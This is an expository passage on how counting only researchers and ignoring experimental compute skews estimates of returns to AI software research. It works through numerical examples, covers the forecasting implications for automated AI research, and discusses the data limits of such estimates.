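In software research, an obvious measure of input is the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues warn that this can miss other inputs, including the compute used for experiments. An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers grows by 25%. Growth rates here are natural logarithms, so the estimate is:

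r = ln 3 / ln 1.25 ≈ 4.9

Now suppose compute is also a research input, grows 4.4-fold a year and has the same weight as researchers:

r = ln 3 / (0.5 × ln 4.4 + 0.5 × ln 1.25) ≈ 1.3

The first estimate attributes progress to researchers even though it came partly from their growing supply of compute. If compute had a weight above about 70%, r would fall below 1.

The break can also make research productivity appear to have risen when only the growth of compute has changed. In the same example, suppose r was always 1.3 and the number of researchers grew by 25% a year throughout, but compute grew only 1.5-fold a year before the break. Efficiency growth would then have settled at about 1.5-fold a year before the break and threefold a year after it. An economist who counted only researchers would estimate an r of about 1.8 for the early period and 4.9 for the later one.

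These estimates matter for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. If research input grows in proportion to the efficiency of algorithms, then under the equation, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. An r of 4.9 would imply rapid acceleration. With an r of 1.3, the result depends on whether compute grows too. If better algorithms increased only the number of AI researchers, while the effective compute for experiments stayed fixed, only half of the research input would grow. The value to compare with 1 would then be about 0.64, and progress would slow. More efficient algorithms might also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would weaken this limit.

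The example makes two important simplifications. First, it uses the growth of compute for final training runs as a stand-in for the growth of experimental compute, which may be slower. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. If performance per dollar improved 1.4-fold, research compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and r would be 1.9. Second, the equal weights are arbitrary, and keeping them fixed assumes that compute can partly replace researchers. Some experiments may need a minimum amount of compute, however many people work on them.

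Earlier economic research offers little help in choosing the weights. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) examines what happens when capital, including computing equipment, becomes more important in producing ideas. The earlier estimates it reviews depend heavily on the model. For example, Porter and Stern obtained values from 0.02 to 1.19 for one exponent in the equation for producing ideas, across three sets of estimates.

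More data would not necessarily narrow the range, because the effects of inputs and outputs are hard to separate when the two grow together. In the US figures, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data about as informative as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Their statistical test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

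Compute growth changed sharply within a few years, so the break could help separate the effect of compute on research from the effect of adding researchers. If the number of researchers had kept growing at its earlier pace, a change in efficiency growth would be evidence of compute's effect. But many more people also entered the field after 2012, so a study would need counts of researchers as well as efficiency estimates from before and after the break.
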